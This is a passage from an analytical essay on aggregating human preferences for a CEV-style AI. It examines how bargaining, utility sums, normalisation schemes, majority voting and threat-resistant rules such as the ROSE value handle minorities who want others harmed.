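Smaller groups still gain something. For example, a hostile 1% could gain up to 11% when H is 10. The concessions could also include suffering, since a delegate willing to give up 0.11 would accept a wonderful future with some regular pain in it, if the pain lowered the future's value by no more than 0.11.

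The reward for hostility disappears only when H is 0, meaning people regard no outcome as worse than neutral. No realistic bound meets that condition, so bounds can't satisfy the commenter's demand that harm bring no gain. Yudkowsky's example on Arbital doesn't need unbounded utility, since its harm ratio is only 100.

### Why rescaling does not help

*CEV-inspired models* rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. This only works for utilities that are already bounded, so it doesn't impose a bound, and it changes nothing in this bargain.

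If p = 1% and H = 99, the disagreement value on the original scale is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0, which is neutral. On the new scale, the worst outcome is 0, the best is 1 and neutral is 0.99. The disagreement value is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, which is neutral again.

On the new scale everyone's disagreement value is 1 − p, whatever their harm ratio. The ratio, H, now determines the neutral point, which is 0.5 if H is 1, about 0.91 if H is 10, and 0.99 if H is 99. A loss of 0.01 is 2% of the gap between neutral and best for someone with an H of 1, and the whole gap for someone with an H of 99. The Nash rule picks the same deal on either scale, because rescaling multiplies each person's gain by a constant and does not change which deal has the largest product of gains. Rescaling does matter for rules that add utilities.

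### Bargains that need no extreme punishment

Cederborg also replied with two variants that do not depend on how LP compares with MP. In one, half of the heretics are mild and would convert as part of a settlement, and half are severe and would not. The fanatics would most like all the heretics punished as much as possible. But they will settle for an outcome in which the mild heretics convert and escape punishment, while the AI hurts the severe heretics as much as it can within certain limits. One limit might be on the kinds of minds it may create and torture. Cederborg argues that the mild heretics will vote for this outcome because nothing else reliably protects them.

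This works even with a modest harm ratio. Suppose that 1% of people are fanatics, that the rest are split equally between mild and severe heretics, and that H is 10. If the mild heretics join the fanatics, the settlement gets 50.5% of the votes and the best outcome gets the severe heretics' 49.5%.

Let c be a mild heretic's loss under the settlement, compared with the best outcome. The mild heretic's delegate expects a lottery, so the expected loss from the deal is 0.505c. Without a deal, the 1% chance of MP gives an expected loss of 0.01 × 11 = 0.11. The mild heretics therefore gain from the deal if c is below about 0.22. The fanatics gain if they value the settlement more than about a fiftieth as much as MP. The AI then counts the votes, finds a majority for the settlement and carries it out.

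With these numbers, no heretic would accept an outcome below neutral for themselves. That does not help the severe heretics, because the mild heretics make the concession that harms them. The mild heretics have to be fairly indifferent to the fate of the severe ones. If the settlement distressed them so much that it was worth −1 to them, c would be 2, and they would agree only if H were at least 100.

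The deal leaves the severe heretics far below their disagreement value, so whether it can be made also depends on the bargaining rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version of the Nash rule excludes any such agreement, but a parliament in which delegates trade votes freely does not.

Cederborg's other variant works like the case of Bill. Someone wants everyone else punished but will give up the punishment for a bonus that hurts nobody, such as extra influence over distant galaxies. Under the formula, wanting worse harm does bring a larger bonus, up to a point. Someone who would inflict a harm of −1 on everyone else can get at most twice an equal share of resources, and someone who would inflict −10 can get at most eleven times an equal share. If everyone's utility has a floor at −10, wanting anything worse brings no further bonus.

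Cederborg stresses that the problem does not depend on religion. He imagines two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff wants other people to have the correct morality, and when he learns that many of them would choose to eat meat even when fully informed, he wants them punished. Cederborg says that PCEV would give one Jeff far more power than a large number of Todds. With a floor at −10, one Jeff could have as much influence as eleven Todds, and without a floor there is no limit to how many Todds he could match.

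### Upper bounds

So far, we have assumed that ordinary people value resources in proportion to the amount. If their utility has an upper bound, a small part of the universe might give them most of what they want, and they would then give up the rest for little in return.

Suppose the first 1% of all resources provides 90% of the value of the best outcome, and the other 99% provides the remaining 10%. With p at 1% and H at 9, ordinary people would give up as much as 10% of the gap in value between the neutral outcome and the best one. That would be 10% of the resources if they valued resources proportionally, but in this case it is 99%.

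Part of this result does not depend on hostility. A group of the same size that wanted resources but no harm could still extract up to 1% of the gap, which is 9.9% of the resources in this example. People who always want more have an advantage over people who are easily satisfied, and wanting to do harm multiplies that advantage by ten.

The ordinary people lose little by their own standards, since they keep 90% of the value of the best outcome. Whoever lives, or could have lived, in the regions they give up may lose more. The hostile group might use those regions to create victims who have no delegate. This resembles Yudkowsky's 2004 example of selfish voters who let others create and torture innocent minds. If the ordinary people care about such victims, the concession is worse for them, and they will give up less.

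An upper bound on the hostile group's own utility can make the group easier to satisfy. If a mild punishment or a few galaxies would give its members most of what they want, they may settle for that. But the ceiling p(1 + H) depends only on the other people's utilities, so it stays the same if the group holds out for more.

An upper bound with no lower bound makes the problem worse. Suppose an ordinary good life is worth 1 on a scale of wellbeing, and a superintelligence could produce anything from +100 to −1,000. The harm ratio is then 10. If a person's utility stops rising at +1 but keeps falling to −1,000, the ratio is 1,000. At a hostile share of 1%, the ceiling rises from 11% to more than 100%. The St. Petersburg game, the usual argument for bounding utility, supports only an upper bound.

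### Bounds people have and bounds designers impose

The commenter makes an empirical claim about human preferences. It holds for people who, like Ana with her floor at −9, would accept some fixed risk of any outcome, even endless torture, if they would otherwise get their best outcome.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, whose writer believes their own utility function is bounded, quotes a reader's comment showing that a bound may be only partial. A person's concern may level off as the number of people affected grows, yet keep rising without limit as a single life gets better. A mugger would fail to sway this person by promising many happy copies of someone, but might succeed by promising a single life of unlimited happiness.

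The same can be true of harm. A heretic might find 10^15 victims little worse than a million, but see no limit to how badly one victim could suffer. Cederborg said his judgement about MP did not rest on the number of minds or years involved, so a bound on those numbers alone would not answer him.

Designers could also impose a floor on the utilities of people whose preferences have none, or whose floor is much lower. Suppose a person's real harm ratio is 1,000, but their delegate counts every outcome below −10 as −10. This helps in the bargain because, with a hostile share of 1%, a faithful delegate would accept an outcome worth −9.01, while the altered one refuses anything below 0.89. The AI never holds the lottery, so the delegate's indifference to outcomes below −10 does no damage in the bargain.

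The alteration does damage when an option carries a real risk. Suppose the delegates consider a successor AI that has a 99% chance of producing the best outcome and a 1% chance of producing the worst. The altered delegate scores this at 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, close to the best possible score. On the person's own scale it is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. The delegate might vote for this AI, although the person would much rather have nothing happen.

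A delegate in PCEV is also meant to represent what the person wants, and the altered delegate doesn't. The designers would decide for everyone how much the worst suffering matters, and Yudkowsky proposed CEV largely to keep programmers from making such decisions.

### The price of a lower bound

Even a bound that accurately describes someone's preferences has implications that are hard to accept. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years, which works with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and reduce the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, and its owner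 dies that night.

Each exchange seems worth making, but the whole series does not. A theory is *reckless* if it favours giving up a certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one. It is *timid* if it implies that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, justifies a tiny loss of probability. The only alternative to both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. People who rank gambles by expected value are timid exactly when they put an upper bound on value, and are otherwise reckless.

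Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity with a raffle ticket that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose someone changes the prize so that it saves 10,000 lives, but has a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. This seems much better. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such steps, the prize saves 10^1003 lives, or none if it fails. If each step is an improvement, the last version must be better than the first, but a timid theory can imply that it is not.

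The same choice arises for suffering, where timidity corresponds to a lower bound. A *negatively reckless* person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of sufficiently many more. Cederborg's heretics choose similarly when they accept LP, although their 1% chance of MP is not tiny. A lower bound rules out negative recklessness. But a person with one will sometimes reject a deal that would greatly reduce their suffering, because it makes some suffering slightly more likely.

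Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of lower bounds because further years of a bad life "do not seem to diminish in their badness". They use good outcomes to illustrate the problem near a bound. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life come very close to the upper bound, and a fair coin decides between those years and an hour of misery. Raising the prize to 10^80 years while adding one second to the misery would make the gamble worse.

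A lower bound has the opposite effect. Suppose that 10^10 years of torture is very close to the floor, and that a coin flip decides between that torture on tails and an hour of pleasure on heads. A person with this utility function should accept 10^80 years of torture on tails in return for one more second of pleasure on heads. In Cederborg's variant, if the settlement brought the severe heretics close to their floor, their delegates might reason the same way and concede almost nothing to shorten the punishment from 10^80 years to 10^10.

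If people care about suffering wherever it occurs, how close their utility is to its lower bound also depends on events nobody can influence. Beckstead and Thomas point out that improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty could not plausibly be trivial just because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago. With a lower bound, a long history of misery in those galaxies could make torture here trivial. This implication doesn't apply to someone who cares only about their own life, but many people care about others too.

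Unbounded utility has problems of its own. It makes the St. Petersburg game better than any prize the game can pay, so a player who won any prize would give it up to play again. Recklessness also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession, which means preferring any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any certain finite payoff. The corresponding attitude to suffering would be disastrous in PCEV. If a superintelligence could inflict the *eternal* torture that Cederborg's fanatics might demand, a delegate with this attitude would accept any finite punishment to remove a single vote for it.

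Utility could instead stay unbounded while the delegates ignore very small probabilities. But in a lottery over 8 billion votes, each vote has a negligible chance of being drawn, so the delegates would ignore them all and have nothing to bargain about. Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and disregards both ends up to a chosen probability, except to break ties. If that probability were 0.1%, a hostile group with less than 0.1% of the votes would lose almost all its leverage. A hostile group with 1% would keep most of its leverage, and if utility had no lower bound, a group with only slightly more than 0.1% could still extract everything by wanting a terrible enough harm.

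## Adding up utilities or counting votes instead of bargaining

The hostile group's leverage in PCEV comes from what the delegates expect to happen if they fail to agree. A CEV could work without an agreement. The AI could add up everyone's utilities for each outcome and choose the outcome with the highest total, or count votes and follow the majority.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities is the aggregation theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences follow expected utility theory, and that the common ranking meant to represent everybody does too. It also assumes that the common ranking respects unanimity. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, it ranks at least as high, and if someone also finds it better, it ranks higher. Given these assumptions, the common ranking must order gambles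 by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with an example. Suppose Ana wants an apple, Ben wants a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. In one coin toss, heads gives each of them the fruit they want and tails gives both a coconut. In another, heads gives Ana her apple and Ben a coconut, while tails gives Ben his strawberry and Ana a coconut. Either toss gives each person a 50% chance of the fruit they want, so neither cares which toss takes place, and the two tosses must rank equally. If the outcome where both get coconuts scores 0, the score for satisfying both people must therefore equal the score for satisfying only Ana plus the score for satisfying only Ben.

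The argument works the same way whatever Ben wants. If he enjoys seeing a stranger suffer, his enjoyment counts in the sum just as the strawberry does, although Harsanyi would have excluded antisocial preferences.

The post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to AI and argues that any rule other than a weighted sum risks a choice that is worse for everybody. In an example from the comments, one person values options A, B and C at 0, 1 and 4, and another values them at 4, 1 and 0. The AI is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or between B and C. A rule that protects whoever does worst picks B in either case, so each person expects 1. A sum picks A in the first case and C in the second, so each expects 2.

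The theorem leaves the weights open, and it doesn't show that the utilities measure how well people's lives go. Amartya Sen thought the second gap left the theorem with little ethical importance. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend its relevance by starting from a separate utilitarian ranking of outcomes that involve no risk. They show that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. Sen's objection matters less for CEV, which aims to combine people's wishes rather than measure their welfare, but the choice of weights matters a great deal.

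### Harm without leverage

Suppose that 1% of people are hostile and everyone else has a harm ratio of 9. If the AI hurts the others as much as possible, the hostile people get 1 each and the others get −9, so the average is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−9) = −8.9. The future that ordinary people like best averages 0.99. The AI chooses that future, and because it doesn't need anyone's consent, the hostile group can't bargain for a different one.

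With a harm ratio of 1,000, the harmful outcome would average about −990. The victims' dread, which gave the hostile group its power in the bargain, counts against the harmful outcome when utilities are added up.

It's also hard to include a disagreement point when adding up utilities. A commenter on the Harsanyi post proposed requiring that the AI leave nobody worse off, in expectation, than they would be without it. In the commenter's example, one agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants 90% of it turned into staples. Without the AI they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. Only a lottery between paperclips and staples can leave both at least as well off as fighting. But an agent that follows expected utility theory never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes, so the requirement conflicts with Harsanyi's first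 premise. Another commenter objected that the requirement would protect a kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave, since freeing the slave would make the kidnapper worse off.

### What a bound does in a sum

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if one added everyone's utilities and ignored their scaling. One reply was that somebody still has to choose the scale. Another was that the sum could favour a *utility monster*, a person whose utilities are so large that they outweigh everyone else's.

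For example, if an outcome makes 8 billion people lose 100 units of utility each, they lose 8 × 10^11, and an AI that adds up utilities will still choose it if one other person gains 10^12. The Harsanyi post's writer replied that a designer can multiply the monster's utilities by a small number. This works if those utilities have an upper bound. Without one, some outcome will give the monster a gain that outweighs everyone else's losses, however small the multiplier. If the monster gains from other people's suffering, the AI will cause that suffering unless their losses outweigh the monster's weighted gain.

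Yudkowsky suggested ruling out utility monsters with an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money. He thought people might have to pay to prevent outcomes as well as to bring them about. Equal budgets would limit what any one person could demand. But if victims had to spend money to prevent harm, they would have less for everything else, so a wish to hurt them would again leave them worse off even if nobody acted on it.

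*CEV-inspired models* puts everyone's utility on a range from 0 to 1, which is a simpler way to stop utility monsters because no individual can add more than 1 to any total. But the same rule caps what a victim can lose. Suppose an outcome moves 1% of people from their best possible life to their worst, and the other 99% gain 0.02 each from watching. Averaged over everyone, the loss is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the gain is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198, so the AI chooses this outcome. If each victim's loss could count as 10, the average loss would be 0.1 and the AI would reject it.

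Multiplying everybody's scale by ten would not protect the victims, because other people's gains would also grow tenfold, to 0.2. Protecting the victims requires giving them a wider scale than other people. A rule that gives a terrified victim a scale ten times as wide must also give one to a passionate fanatic, unless it includes some way to distinguish them.

The fewer victims there are, the less each other person needs to gain for the sum to favor harming them. With one victim in a population of 8 billion, each of the others needs to gain only slightly more than one eight-billionth of their utility range. Adding up utilities on this scale gives a small hostile group little power over the majority, but it also does little to protect small groups from a majority that mildly enjoys their suffering.

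### Who gains from equal ranges

A 0-to-1 range also gives more weight to people who have little to fear. For a person with a harm ratio of 99, everything between a neutral future and the best one is in the top hundredth of the scale. If the hostile 1% don't care about their own safety, their scale runs from 0, for a future run by ordinary people, to 1, for a future in which they control all resources or do the harm they want.

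Giving this group a share x of all resources raises each member's score by x and lowers each ordinary person's score by x / (1 + H). The total rises if

0.01 > 0.99 / (1 + H),

which is true when H is above 98. The AI then gives the group everything. This is almost the same threshold as in the bargain, where a hostile 1% with all the bargaining power could take everything at a harm ratio of 99.

This result doesn't depend on hostility, since a peaceful group with equally little to fear would also get everything. If the hostile people dread torture as much as others do, their wish for resources also shrinks to a hundredth of the scale, and they get nothing. How much they feared for themselves made no difference in the bargain.

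*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on ways of rescaling utilities, says it is unclear why the worst outcome should affect how much somebody's other wishes count, and that including it seems to invite extortion. A commenter suggested giving one dollar the same value on every scale instead, but noted that this could go badly wrong for a moral theory that gives dollars almost no value. Similarly, if a fanatic cares about punishment and almost nothing about money, equalising the value of a dollar would enormously increase the weight given to their wish for punishment.

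MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject equal ranges for a different reason in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If both theories have equal ranges, lying is as bad under the second theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is under the first, so Sophie must tell the truth. Equal ranges give too much influence to theories that sort all options into two classes, because every choice between the classes uses the theory's full range.

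Some people sort futures this way too. Suppose 1% of the population have a utility of 1 if all heretics receive some fixed punishment and 0 otherwise. Total utility is higher with the punishment if it lowers everyone else's utility by less than 0.01 / 0.99, or about 1% of their range. A delegate in the bargain would concede roughly the same amount to a group of this size.

### Equal variance and the man who wants one thing

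MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively prefer to give each theory or person an "equal say" by equalising the *variance* of their utilities. Variance measures how widely a person's utilities spread across the options, as the average squared distance from their mean utility. With two options, a utility function is a point on a graph whose coordinates are its scores for the two options. Functions that are indifferent between the options lie on a diagonal line and have no influence on the choice. The further a function is from that line, the more influence it has. Equalising the variance puts every function at the same distance from the line, and the method extends to any finite number of options.

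In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg tests this rule on a person called Bob. The options are the successor AIs that the first AI could build. Bob gives the highest utility to one exact design, put in complete control as soon as possible, and the lowest to all the others.

To see how much influence Bob gets, suppose there are K options and he initially assigns utility 1 to his favourite and 0 to the rest. His mean utility is 1/K and his variance is (1/K)(1 − 1/K), so his standard deviation is about 1/√K. Rescaling the standard deviation to 1 multiplies his utilities by about √K, which puts his favourite about √K above every other option.

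An ordinary person likes many designs nearly as much as the best one and dislikes many others nearly as much as the worst. If half the options score +1 and half score −1, the standard deviation is 1 and the range is 2. If Bob's choice is the worst possible outcome for each of 8 billion people, together they can lose at most 1.6 × 10^10. Bob wins when √K is larger than that, where K is the number of options, so he needs about 2.6 × 10^20 options. Designs that differ in 68 independent yes-or-no details would provide that many.

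Cederborg's argument also covers two related rules that MacAskill and colleagues consider, and the same calculation shows that Bob needs even fewer options under those:

| What the rule makes equal | Bob's peak | Options Bob needs to outvote 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Range | the same as anyone's | he never can |
| Variance | about √K | 2.6 × 10^20 |
| Average distance from the median option | about K | 1.6 × 10^10 |
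| Average difference between two options | about K/2 | 3.2 × 10^10 |

Everyone in this example has bounded utility, including Bob, and the difference in utility between his best and worst outcomes might be small before rescaling. The rule itself turns him into a utility monster, so a bound can limit his influence only if it applies to the rescaled utilities.

Less extreme people benefit too. If only one option in a hundred satisfies somebody, their peak is about 10, which is five times an ordinary person's range. The rule gives more influence to people who are harder to satisfy, and some wishes to harm are very hard to satisfy. Suppose the options are equally weighted and include every combination of punishing or sparing 70 particular people, and a fanatic is satisfied only if all 70 suffer. Only one combination in 2^70 satisfies the fanatic, so their peak is about 3.4 × 10^10, enough to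 outvote everyone on Earth. Somebody who insisted just as rigidly that all 70 go free would cancel the fanatic out. But a victim who mainly cares about their own fate would be satisfied with half of the combinations, and would have only an ordinary person's influence.

According to Cederborg, the problem does not arise when one person is undecided between moral theories, because that person considers far fewer actions. With 20 options, a theory that accepts only one of them gets a peak of about 4.6, a little more than twice an ordinary range.

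### How to count the options

These results depend on treating every slightly different AI as a separate option with the same weight. MacAskill and colleagues recognise that their rule needs a way to weight options, and they propose using the decision-maker's prior probabilities, those held before seeing any evidence. If Bob's favourite has weight m, his peak is about 1/√m. With a weight of one in a thousand, his peak is about 31.6, which lets him outvote 15 people. For him to outvote 8 billion, the weight has to be below about 4 × 10^-21.

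The reply therefore works if the designers group the options coarsely enough, but needing to group them is itself a weakness. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* shows that under equal variance, adding duplicates of existing options can change how much each utility function counts. Distinctions that nobody cares about, such as the colour of a proposal's ink, can do the same. Equal ranges don't have this defect, because a copy of an option can't change anyone's best or worst score. A commenter there also warned that someone could exploit such methods by controlling how the options are listed.

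Cederborg answers that the method of counting makes no difference. However one lists the possible AIs, ordinary people have many near-best and many near-worst options, while Bob has only one that he values. This shows that Bob's preferences will always be more concentrated than theirs, but not that his peak will always be high enough to win, which depends on the weight of his favourite.

But removing duplicates would not stop Bob. Two options are duplicates only if everyone is indifferent between them, and Bob cares about exactly the details that everyone else ignores. If the designers merge his favourite with similar designs anyway, they are overriding his preference, and they need a reason other than disliking the result. Changing the weights without merging options doesn't prevent the problem in general either. Weights must sum to 1, so if there are more than 2.6 × 10^20 options, at least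 one has a weight low enough to give control to anyone who wants only that option. Real people may not have such a wish, and Cederborg describes Bob as a highly unusual mind.

### Majority rule

Counting votes avoids every problem of scale, because a vote records only which option somebody prefers. Bob gets one vote, and neither bounds on utility nor harm ratios make any difference.

Many voting rules satisfy the *Condorcet criterion*, which requires that an option win if it beats each of the others in a one-on-one vote. Cederborg objects that a united 51% might have a faint wish to see the other 49% hurt. Hurting them would then beat every alternative by 51 to 49, so any rule that meets the criterion would select it. Adding up utilities, with each person's scaled from 0 to 1, would not. If each member of the minority lost 1, members of the majority would have to gain more than 0.96 on average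 for the harm to win.

Letting people vote on lotteries does not help. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the foundations of AI, has proposed a version of the criterion in which the options are lotteries over outcomes. The majority prefers getting its favourite outcome for certain to any lottery that might produce something else, so that outcome wins by 51 to 49. Maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Maura-Rivero and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* for training AI systems on people's preferences, give the same result. The rule picks a lottery that no other lottery would beat in a majority vote, and when one option beats all the others, that option gets all the probability.

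Democracies use majority votes without such results because a narrow majority can't easily crush 49% of the population. Constitutions and courts restrain it, and people with only a faint wish to persecute others would not risk civil war to do so, but a superintelligence could remove that risk.

The example works only if more than half of humanity shares the wish after extrapolation. If the majority were 51% of humanity, and people making up just two of those percentage points preferred to leave the minority alone, the harmful option would lose. Cederborg thinks united majorities may be more likely than they seem, because extrapolation and clever AIs could help people coordinate, and some people may value agreeing with the majority for its own sake.

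CEV's coherence requirement may not prevent this. In Arbital's description, the AI acts to the extent that "most existing humans" would want the same things, and 51% is literally most people. Yudkowsky's 2004 rules gave extra force to strong objections, which would have protected the minority, but he had stopped treating those rules as a fixed part of the AI's starting procedure.

### The parliament without its lottery

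Telling PCEV's delegates that the option with the most votes will win would end the fanatics' leverage, provided the other 99% agree on what is best.

The same change frees a united majority from any need to compromise. Suppose a future in which nobody gets hurt is worth 1 to each member of the 51%, and hurting the minority would raise this to 1.02. If the minority would otherwise vote for a future worth 0 to the majority, then under the lottery a breakdown in talks is worth 0.51 × 1.02 + 0.49 × 0 ≈ 0.52 to each member of the majority, so they agree to give up the harm in return for a guaranteed 1. They would agree even if the minority's favourite future were worth 0.97 to them. If the most votes win instead, the majority can have 1.02 for certain, and the minority has nothing to offer in exchange.

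The lottery therefore both protects the 49% and empowers the fanatics by giving every group some chance of deciding everything. Cederborg concludes that without the lottery, any united majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

He also says that removing the lottery would stop a tiny group of fanatics from dominating the outcome. That is true when most people agree, but not necessarily when they are divided. If two rival blocs have 49.5% of the votes each and a hostile group has the other 1%, any two of them make a majority, so the hostile group is as useful a partner as either large bloc. It could offer one bloc its votes in return for permission to hurt the other. That bloc would have a reason to refuse only if its members cared what happened to their rivals, or if the rivals made a better offer.

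## Threats made as a tactic, and values adopted for gain

The hostile groups described so far want the harm they bargain over. People who don't want it can also threaten harm, because others will make concessions to avoid it. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's theory of bargaining to cover threats, and its model can be used to calculate how much a threat gains for the person making it.

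### The price of a threat

Suppose Ana and Ben get 10 units of money to divide if they agree, and nothing if they don't. They take 5 each. Now suppose that before the talks, Ben commits to carrying out an act if the talks fail that would cost him 1 and Ana 5. The disagreement point falls from 0 each to −1 for Ben and −5 for Ana, so an agreement is worth 16 more in total than failure. If they share that gain equally, each gets 8 more than at the disagreement point, which leaves Ben with 7 and Ana with 3.

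In Nash's model both parties choose their threats first, knowing that the deal will depend on them. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, give a formula for the result when the parties can pay each other. The two payoffs add up to the largest total available, and they differ by as much as they would if the talks failed. Ben is 4 ahead of Ana at the disagreement point, so he finishes 4 ahead. A threat that would lower the other party's payoff by h and the threatener's own by c therefore raises the threatener's final payoff by (h − c) / 2. Ben gains nothing from a threat that would hurt him as much as Ana.

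A floor under Ana's utility caps Ben's gain. If no outcome can count as worse than −B for her, h can't exceed B, and Ben gains at most (B − c) / 2. Without a floor, he can take all 10 by threatening a harm of 11, and Ana's savings too by threatening more. Ben's threat counts in full because he is certain to carry it out if the talks fail, whereas in PCEV the harm a hostile group can offer to drop is discounted by its small chance of winning the lottery.

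If Ana can make the same threat, the two threats cancel out and each gets 5 again, although each would now lose 6 if they failed to agree. Bargainers in Nash's model always reach agreement, so neither suffers that loss, but real bargainers might misjudge each other and fail to agree.

Nash also has to assume that commitments are binding, because once the talks have failed, carrying out the threat only leaves Ben worse off by 1, so he would rather not do it. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcement is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. Delegates in a CEV might meet only once, so their power to make binding threats depends on what the designer allows.

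Allowing tactical threats in PCEV would undo much of the protection that the lottery gives to minorities. Suppose two blocs hold 51% and 49% of the votes, and each wants all the resources. Each has a harm ratio of 50, and neither cares what happens to the other. If every delegate votes for their favourite outcome when talks fail, the disagreement values are 0.51 and 0.49, and the blocs divide the resources in those proportions. If delegates can instead commit to voting for the other bloc's worst outcome, the majority's disagreement value is 0.49 × (−50) = −24.5 and the minority's is 0.51 × (−50) = −25.5. The difference is 1, so Nash's formula gives the majority (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, or all the resources. With a harm ratio of 10, the majority would get 60%.

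This calculation treats each bloc as a single bargainer and resources as money, but real delegates might fail to act together. The designer can also prevent the problem by setting a rule in advance that, if the talks fail, each delegate votes for the outcome their person likes best, whatever the delegate said during the talks. Tactical threats between delegates then have no force, although a sincerely hostile delegate still votes for harm.

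### A bargaining rule that resists threats

Outside a parliament, a designer may be unable to control what happens when talks fail, but the rule for dividing gains can still give threats less weight. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, illustrate Nash's rule with two hot-dog vendors, here called Carol and Dave. Carol earns $3 per customer and Dave earns $1. The beach has 200 customers and the airport has 80, and vendors who choose the same place split its customers equally.

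Carol and Dave earn the most in total if Carol takes the beach and earns $600 while Dave takes the airport and earns $80. If they don't cooperate, both go to the beach, where Carol earns $300 and Dave earns $100. Nash's rule, known in this setting as the *coco value*, gives each half of the $680 total, then moves half of the $200 difference between their beach earnings from Dave to Carol. Carol ends up with $440 and Dave with $240, so she pays him $160 to stay away from the beach.

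Dave would earn only $20 more at the beach than at the airport, but his presence there would cost Carol $300. Most of her payment therefore reflects the damage he could do. Dave would go to the beach if he could not bargain, so under Elhauge's test his threat isn't contrived. Under the formula, Carol would pay him in the same way even if the threat were contrived.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes the imaginary contest behind the coco value. The players split into two coalitions, and each coalition tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's, which rewards players who are good at hurting others. Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, proposed replacing the coco value with the *ROSE value* (random-order surplus extraction), in which players pursue only their own utility.

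For two players, a coin toss decides who moves first. The first mover commits to an action, expecting the other to respond selfishly, but can pay the other for a more useful response. The second mover grants the first mover the payoff they would get this way, proposes the arrangement with the highest total payoff, and keeps the rest. The ROSE value is each player's average payoff over the two orders.

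If Carol moves first, she takes the beach. Dave could earn $100 by joining her, so she pays him $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If Dave moves first, he commits to the beach and pays Carol $60 to go to the airport, which leaves him $140. Carol then offers to swap places, topping up Dave's earnings to $140 and keeping $540. Averaged over the two cases, Carol gets $560 and Dave gets $120, so she pays him $40 instead of $160.

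The rule also defeats Ben's threat to destroy 5 units of Ana's utility. Carrying out the threat would lower what Ana could get by acting selfishly, but it would lower the total by at least as much, so Ben could extract nothing extra and the split would remain 5 each.

Under the ROSE value, someone who sincerely wants to hurt another person still gains something, but the amount no longer depends on how much the victim would suffer. Suppose hurting Ana is worth 1 unit of money to Ben and would cost her 9, and her only option is to pay him not to do it. The coco value gives him 5, which is half of 1 + 9. The ROSE value gives him 1, because that is all he loses by leaving her alone. A floor under Ana's utility would not change that payment, though it matters a great deal in the other bargains.

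This result has a serious limitation for CEV because it requires a common scale like money, which brings back the problem of normalisation. If hurting Ana counts on the chosen scale as a gain of 10 for Ben and a loss of only 9 for her, then hurting her produces the higher total, and both rules let him do it. Appel extends the ROSE value to cases without money, but those cases can have several solutions, and the players would need a further round of bargaining to choose one.

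Appel calls the rule threat-resistant rather than threat-proof because it handles only threats that do the same damage whatever the victim does. Ben might instead find an action that ruins every response Ana could make except surrender. If both players develop such actions, whoever moves first wins, and the ROSE value approaches a coin toss over who gets their way. The loser in ordinary bargaining can limit how much the winner takes by walking away, but people subject to a superintelligence can't, so for them the coin toss might be no better than the random-dictator baseline.

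The rule can also underpay people who have done nothing wrong. One reader imagined a baker who has baked a loaf and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away. The baker gains nothing by throwing it away, so the ROSE value gives him one cent. He can get a proper price only by agreeing on one before he bakes.

### Refusing to pay

Ana could also refuse to give in, whatever rule applies. A known policy of refusal deters bluffers, but if she refuses every offer she finds unfair, she'll lose many deals with people who honestly disagree with her about fairness.

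Yudkowsky suggested a compromise for that problem. Someone who thinks $100 should be split equally, and is offered only $40, accepts with a probability just below 5/6. The other party can then expect slightly less than 5/6 × $60 = $50, so they gain nothing by offering less than an equal split, but the two still usually reach a deal.

The same method works against Ben's demand for 7 out of 10. Suppose Ana accepts with probability 3/4, and if she refuses, Ben carries out his threat, so he loses 1 and she loses 5. He expects 0.75 × 7 − 0.25 × 1 = 5, the same as he would get without threatening, and Ana expects only 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1. If her probability of accepting is slightly lower, he expects less than 5 and has no reason to threaten her.

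Now suppose Ben wants to hurt Ana, and doing so is worth +6 to him instead of −1. He gets 7 if she accepts his demand and 6 if she refuses. He gets more than 5 however likely she is to refuse, so no policy of hers can make the demand unprofitable.

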